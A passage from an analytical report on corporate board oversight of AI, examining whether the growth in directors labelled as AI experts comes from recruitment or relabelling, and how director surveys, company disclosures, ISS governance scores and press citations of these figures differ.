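A rising count can mean that boards recruited AI experts or that companies began describing existing directors as AI experts. The evidence suggests both happened, and the new descriptions probably account for much of the rise in US filings.

EY found that most Fortune 100 companies that added AI experience to directors' biographies in 2025 did so for people already on the board. The experience ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics. Some companies recruited new directors, including the chief executive of a specialised AI company and a venture investor in AI businesses.

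Morgan Stanley's data also suggest that companies relabelled existing directors rather than recruiting heavily for AI. Of the almost 700 directors with AI skills, 62% joined their boards in 2022 or earlier, compared with 63% of all non-executives. Heavy recruiting would have made the directors with AI skills noticeably newer than the rest. The 62% amounts to more than 400 people, whereas EY's figure for 2022 is 1% of directors, or about 55 seats. Most of those 400 were therefore already on S&P 500 boards when hardly any proxy statement credited a director with AI experience. Morgan Stanley suggests that companies don't necessarily expect a director to have led AI adoption as an executive, which may be true, but relabelling also explains the numbers.

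Boards appoint too few new directors each year for recruitment to easily explain all of the increases. New directors made up 8.6% of S&P 500 directors in 2025, according to The Conference Board, or about 470 people, and 44% of companies appointed none. In EY's data, the share of directors with AI experience rose from 1% to 5% over four years, or about 220 more seats. Recruitment could account for all of that rise if roughly one in nine new directors had AI experience. The jump in the ISS data is harder to explain this way. At the 2025 rate of turnover, about 280 companies appoint a new director in a year, and two-thirds of them would have had to appoint their first director with AI skills to add 185 companies to the count.

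ISS-Corporate's *Proxy Season Board Composition* (2026) names risk management, strategic planning and mergers as skills that have become more common in new directors, but doesn't mention AI. The omission is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only the 20 skills that companies disclose most often, and AI may not be one of them.

Tufford and colleagues made the best attempt to separate the two explanations. They used each director's latest biography for the whole period, so a person who counted as an expert in 2025 also counted in 2021. A board could then gain an expert only by changing its members. The share of boards with an expert still rose from 15% to 25%, which is evidence that some of the growth came from recruitment. The increase probably overstates recruitment, though, because the method may miss experts on the earlier boards. A director who left in 2022 has no later biography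 from that board, and companies were less likely to mention AI experience then.

An article on the website of New Zealand's Institute of Directors calls the relabelling "skills inflation". Its author attended a US conference where the share of attendees reporting a dedicated AI expert on their board rose from 5% in 2023 to 25% in 2024. The author argues that board turnover couldn't explain the rise, because AI experts would have had to fill nearly every new seat. Directors may instead have been rebranding their digital skills or overrating what they learned from a few courses.

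The argument overstates how many new seats would have to go to experts. At the S&P 500's 2025 turnover rate, putting an expert on another 20% of boards would take about one new seat in five. That is still implausibly many, so the suspicion is reasonable, but the poll's attendees may also have differed from one year to the next. The share of attendees whose boards had "some knowledge" of AI fell from 49% to 36% while the share with a dedicated expert rose. This supports the suspicion better, because one would expect it if some boards had just begun calling a knowledgeable member an expert.

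A company that newly describes a director as having AI experience may be describing that director accurately. In 2022 it may have seen no reason to mention the experience. Investors have since given companies a reason. According to EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI*, some investors say that a skills matrix marked "technology" may no longer be specific enough. A more precise label can correct an earlier undercount. But companies write these labels themselves, which The Conference Board calls "a major caveat" for skills matrices in general.

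Morgan Stanley expects boards to keep deepening sitting directors' knowledge of AI, which may help a board more than adding one specialist to whom everyone else defers. Several investors consulted by the MSCI Institute thought that a minimum level of AI literacy across the whole board might matter more than one expert, partly because credentials in this field go out of date quickly. But so far the disclosures offer little evidence that learning explains the rise in reported expertise. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Fortune 100 companies citing AI in a director's biography rose by 12 percentage points, while the share describing AI education for the board rose from 8% to 11%. Companies may train directors without saying so in a proxy statement. Citigroup discloses training that covers AI but names no AI expert, so a count of expert directors does not reflect that training.

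## What do directors say in surveys, and does disclosure match practice?

Directors report more board attention to AI in surveys than companies disclose in their filings. In 2025, 62% of respondents told the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership organisation, that their full board had set aside agenda time for AI. That year, about 22% of S&P 500 companies and 6% of the smaller companies in the Russell 3000 disclosed that the board or a committee oversees AI. A board can discuss AI without taking on oversight of it, and the two samples contain different companies, so the size of the gap means little. But the gap suggests that many boards discuss AI at companies that disclose no oversight of it.

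### The main surveys and their questions

Deloitte has surveyed directors and executives about AI twice. It published the first results in October 2024 (Deloitte, 2024), and its *Governance of AI* gives the second set, from early 2025. The NACD figure comes from the *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey*. PwC, another large accounting firm, asks about AI in its yearly survey of directors at US public companies, most recently in the *2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* and the *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*.

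| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, May–July 2024 | 468 directors and executives in 57 countries | How often AI is on the board's agenda | 45% not on the agenda |
| | | The board's knowledge and experience of AI | 79% limited or none |
| Deloitte, January–February 2025 | 695 directors and executives in 56 countries | How often AI is on the board's agenda | 31% not on the agenda |
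| | | The board's knowledge and experience of AI | 66% limited or none |
| NACD, 2025 | 146 people who serve on or support US public company boards | Which of 13 AI oversight activities the board has performed | 62% set aside full-board agenda time |
| PwC, 2025 | 556 directors of US public companies | How the board uses AI in its oversight role | 35% use it in some way |
| PwC, 2026 | 594 directors of US public companies | Which skills the board needs to strengthen (up to three) | 71% chose AI |

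PwC's 35% comes from a question about how boards use AI as a tool in their own work, not whether they oversee the company's use of it. The most common use, at 23%, was staying informed about emerging trends. But PwC's summary describes the 35% as boards that "have incorporated AI and GenAI into their oversight roles", and the news site CIO Dive used nearly the same words in an article about boardrooms falling behind their companies on AI. A reader could easily conclude that 65% of boards don't oversee AI. In the same survey, PwC also asked whether the board had an approach to overseeing the company's use of AI, such as a reporting schedule or a responsible committee. That question would be a better source for a claim about oversight.

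The 71% from 2026 is also easy to overstate. Directors could pick up to three skills, and 71% included AI among them. But PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* describes this as 71% of directors calling AI the capability "most in need of strengthening". The figure also isn't the share of boards without AI expertise, since a board with an AI specialist may still want to know more.

NACD's press release contains a similar slip. It calls AI "a routine topic for over 60% of boards" (NACD, 2025), but the 62% figure includes any board that had ever set aside time for a full-board discussion of AI. Deloitte's 2025 survey did ask about frequency, and 17% of respondents said that AI was on the agenda at every meeting, 33% said twice a year and 19% said once a year.

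### Why the surveys don't form a trend

Differences between surveys can look like changes over time. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (March 2026) reports a figure nine points above Deloitte's 17% for early 2025. But the consulting firm surveyed a separate group of 772 people, and the difference between the two samples could easily explain the gap. Comparing surveys can also suggest a false decline. In Deloitte's 2025 survey, 69% of respondents had AI on the board agenda, against 62% in NACD's survey a few months later.

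The samples differ enough to affect comparisons between the surveys. Only 42% of Deloitte's respondents in 2025 served at listed companies, and 54% represented organisations with less than $1 billion in revenue. All of PwC's respondents were directors of US public companies, 70% of which had revenue above $1 billion. NACD, which trains directors, surveys its own members, who may follow new subjects more closely than other directors do.

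People also choose whether to answer, and those whose boards are busy with AI are probably more willing to complete a questionnaire about it. This selection bias is a bigger problem for Deloitte's survey, which is entirely about AI, than for PwC's and NACD's general surveys of board practice.

The two editions of Deloitte's survey are easier to compare with each other. The share of boards without AI on the agenda fell 14 points between them. If both samples had been random, the margin of error on that fall would be about six points, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. Part of the fall could still come from a change in who answered, especially since the surveys were only about seven months apart.

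Deloitte's 2025 survey also counts executives, who made up 16% of respondents. Executives tend to be critical of boards. In PwC and The Conference Board's *Board effectiveness* (2026), only 41% of them rated their boards excellent or good. But there are too few executives in Deloitte's sample to explain the 66% of respondents who reported limited or no AI knowledge. The share among directors alone must be between about 60%, if every executive gave that answer, and 79%, if none did.

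A more serious problem is that directors are judging their own boards. *Split Decisions* (2026), a survey of 625 CEOs and board members by the consulting firm BCG, found that 75% of board members rated their AI knowledge as level with or ahead of their peers'. This is consistent with Deloitte's 66%, because a director who knows little about AI can be level with peers who also know little. The CEOs were more critical of boards, with nearly 40% saying that boards lacked an informed view of how AI is reshaping growth strategy. But boards supervise CEOs, so the CEOs' answers aren't neutral either.

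The best evidence of a trend comes from NACD, which asks directors every quarter to name up to five top business issues for their board's next quarter. In June 2026, 65% of 132 respondents from public companies included AI, up from 27% in the first quarter of 2025, according to Sikora (2026), in *NACD Quarterly Survey*. The rise of 38 points is well beyond the eight or nine points by which each figure could be off with samples of this size. Sikora links part of the new concern to cybersecurity, after Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software. The question therefore measures how urgent AI seems to directors, who may name it even if their board has no regular oversight of it.

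Newer surveys mostly cover other topics. Deloitte had apparently not published a third edition of its AI survey by early December 2026. Its *How trends can shape board oversight of rapidly evolving technologies* cites a survey of 739 directors and executives, but that survey covers emerging technology in general. Another Deloitte survey, of 92 public and 14 private companies, covers boards' own use of AI tools. Most respondents weren't sure whether their directors used any.

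NACD's 2026 survey, which covered strategy, risk and human capital, had 192 respondents, 92% of them independent directors (NACD, 2026). Fewer than half of the boards had reviewed how AI, other new technologies and the resulting workforce changes would affect their talent strategy (NACD, *Survey Analysis*, 2026). In 2025, 53% had asked management how AI could affect future workforce needs. The lower 2026 figure isn't evidence that boards lost interest, because reviewing the effects on strategy is more demanding than asking management a question.

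### What filings leave out

Selective replies to the NACD survey are unlikely to explain the whole difference between its 62% and the 22% of S&P 500 companies that disclosed oversight. If only 22% of boards had set aside time for AI, their directors would need to have been about six times as likely as other directors to answer, which would be surprising in a general survey of board practice.

Education is another activity that companies seldom disclose. In 2025, 48% of Deloitte's respondents said their boards were receiving basic education on AI. EY found that only 11% of Fortune 100 companies described AI education for the board that year, though these very large companies usually disclose more than others. NACD's figure was 18%, but it asked whether boards had established an education plan, so a board that had one afternoon of training could count in Deloitte's figure but not in NACD's.

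Survey figures for formal oversight are closer to the disclosure figures. In the NACD survey, 27% of respondents said their board had written AI oversight into committee charters, slightly more than the 22% of S&P 500 companies that disclosed oversight. Many NACD respondents probably serve at smaller companies, where disclosure is much rarer, so some formal oversight seems to go undisclosed. But much of the board activity missing from filings is probably discussion at boards that haven't assigned AI oversight to a committee.

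### Why disclosure can rise without a change in practice

Companies now have a reason to disclose AI oversight that they didn't have in 2023. In late October 2025, ISS STOXX added three AI questions to its Governance QualityScore for US companies, as Ervine reported:

- whether the board has oversight over AI
- how many directors have AI skills
- whether the company has policies and procedures for developing, deploying and monitoring AI

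Companies could check the recorded answers and submit corrections from November 10 to 21, before the new scores came out. According to ISS STOXX, the rating uses only disclosed information, so a company can't earn a "yes" by privately explaining what its board does. If the board already discusses AI, adding one sentence to the proxy statement may be enough. The three questions are a small part of a rating that uses up to 209 factors for a company, but few of the others are likely to be as easy to improve.

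The question about directors may affect wording even more. The answer is a number, so a company that wants a better one has an incentive to list AI expertise for every director who can plausibly claim it. ISS STOXX's public description of the method doesn't explain how the number affects the score.

The November check, which let companies point out disclosures that ISS's analysts had missed, may also have affected the counts. ISS pulled the data in January 2026, after the check, for its finding that 8% of companies disclose AI oversight. Large companies have more staff to review their data. If they took part more often, the data would somewhat overstate the difference between large and small companies.

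Investors may want more precise skills matrices without wanting more AI experts on boards. Those EY consulted did not expect every board to have one. Most cared more about how the whole board was building its knowledge, and a few thought expertise should be in proportion to how much the company is betting on AI. EY advises boards to respond by adding specific technology skills to the skills matrix and director biographies, which a company can do without appointing or training anyone.

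Disclosure of directors' cybersecurity expertise offers a precedent for AI. No SEC rule requires it, but EY found that 71% of Fortune 100 companies cited such expertise in at least one director's biography, up from 34% in 2018. Some of those companies probably recruited specialists and others probably rewrote biographies, but the count doesn't distinguish between them.

Directors' answers suggest that most boards aren't recruiting for AI expertise. In Deloitte's 2025 survey, 10% said their boards were adding AI specialists as directors, while 59% said members were educating themselves. In PwC's 2025 survey, 16% said their board planned to add AI expertise within a year. A year later, 81% of PwC's respondents rated cultural fit as very important in choosing the next director, compared with 27% for specialised expertise such as AI or cybersecurity. Recruitment at 10% to 16% of boards a year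 could still explain much of the increase in EY's count of companies with an AI-experienced director, but not the sudden jump in the ISS data.

### Whether disclosure goes with better oversight

Companies that have a director with AI skills often don't publish rules for using AI. In ISS's January 2026 data, 481 companies (16%) had such a director and 275 (9%) disclosed an AI policy, so at least 206 of the companies with an AI-skilled director (43%) disclosed no policy. Some must have unpublished rules. In the NACD survey, 36% of respondents said their board had adopted an AI governance framework.

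Few boards in that survey had gone far beyond discussion and risk assessment. About half had assessed the risks of AI, but only 23% had audited where the company was using it, and 6% (nine respondents) had established metrics for management's reports. Without agreed metrics, directors depend heavily on what management chooses to tell them. A company can truthfully disclose that its board oversees AI even if the board has neither done an audit nor set metrics.

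By the MSCI Institute's stricter count, only 14% of boards had an AI expert in a position to use that expertise. This is probably more useful than a count of all experts, but it shows only that a director could influence decisions about AI. An expert in that position may never raise the subject.

Evidence on company performance is weaker. *The AI reckoning*, a report for the consulting firm McKinsey by Baig, Dave and colleagues (2025), cites a 2025 study by the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, which found that companies with "digitally and AI-savvy boards" outperformed their peers by 10.9 percentage points in return on equity. Companies without such boards were 3.8% below their industry average. This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, because profitable companies can more easily attract sought-after directors and invest in technology. The study also combines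 digital and AI knowledge, so the result may have little to do with AI knowledge. A better test would follow companies before and after an AI expert joined the board and compare them with similar companies that appointed someone else.

Protiviti reports that organisations whose boards regularly discuss AI get significantly higher returns from it. The cause is uncertain here too. Boards may discuss AI more because their companies' projects have succeeded, and those whose companies have spent little on AI have less to discuss. Respondents who are enthusiastic about AI may also give favourable answers about both board discussion and returns.

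### Old figures in new articles

Old figures can circulate for years after the practices they describe have changed. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (April 2026) cited "another recent report" for the finding that 13% of S&P 500 companies have a director with AI expertise. That number matches ISS-Corporate's first count, from 2022–23 filings. Axios had published the same number two years earlier, crediting ISS-Corporate (Heath, 2024). By April 2026, ISS-Corporate had reported 20% for 2024, and in May it reported 31% for 2025.

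Axios also credited McKinsey with a survey in which 66% of directors said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" with AI and nearly one in three said AI wasn't on the agenda. Both numbers and the quoted phrase match Deloitte's 2025 survey. Baig and colleagues had attributed them only to "a global survey of directors". Their footnote cites a post by Marks, Abrash and Probst, in *Governance of AI*, which summarises the Deloitte results. The footnote also lists a 2024 McKinsey board survey, which may be why Axios credited McKinsey. Both Axios and Baig and colleagues described the respondents as directors, although about one in six was an executive.

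A third figure changed when Axios repeated it. Baig and colleagues wrote that, as of 2024, 39% of Fortune 100 companies *disclosed* some form of board oversight of AI, counting a committee, a director with AI expertise or an ethics board. The Axios article omits the date and says that 39% of Fortune 100 boards *have* any form of oversight, which wrongly treats companies that disclosed nothing as having no oversight. The original date is also unclear, because McKinsey's footnote dates its assessment of the Fortune 100 to August 2025.

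Axios also cited NACD's finding that 6% of boards have a dedicated committee to oversee AI. NACD's wording was "dedicated technology committee", and 27% of respondents in the same survey had added AI to their committ

charters. A reader of the article would reasonably but wrongly think that the other 94% of boards had not assigned AI to any committee.
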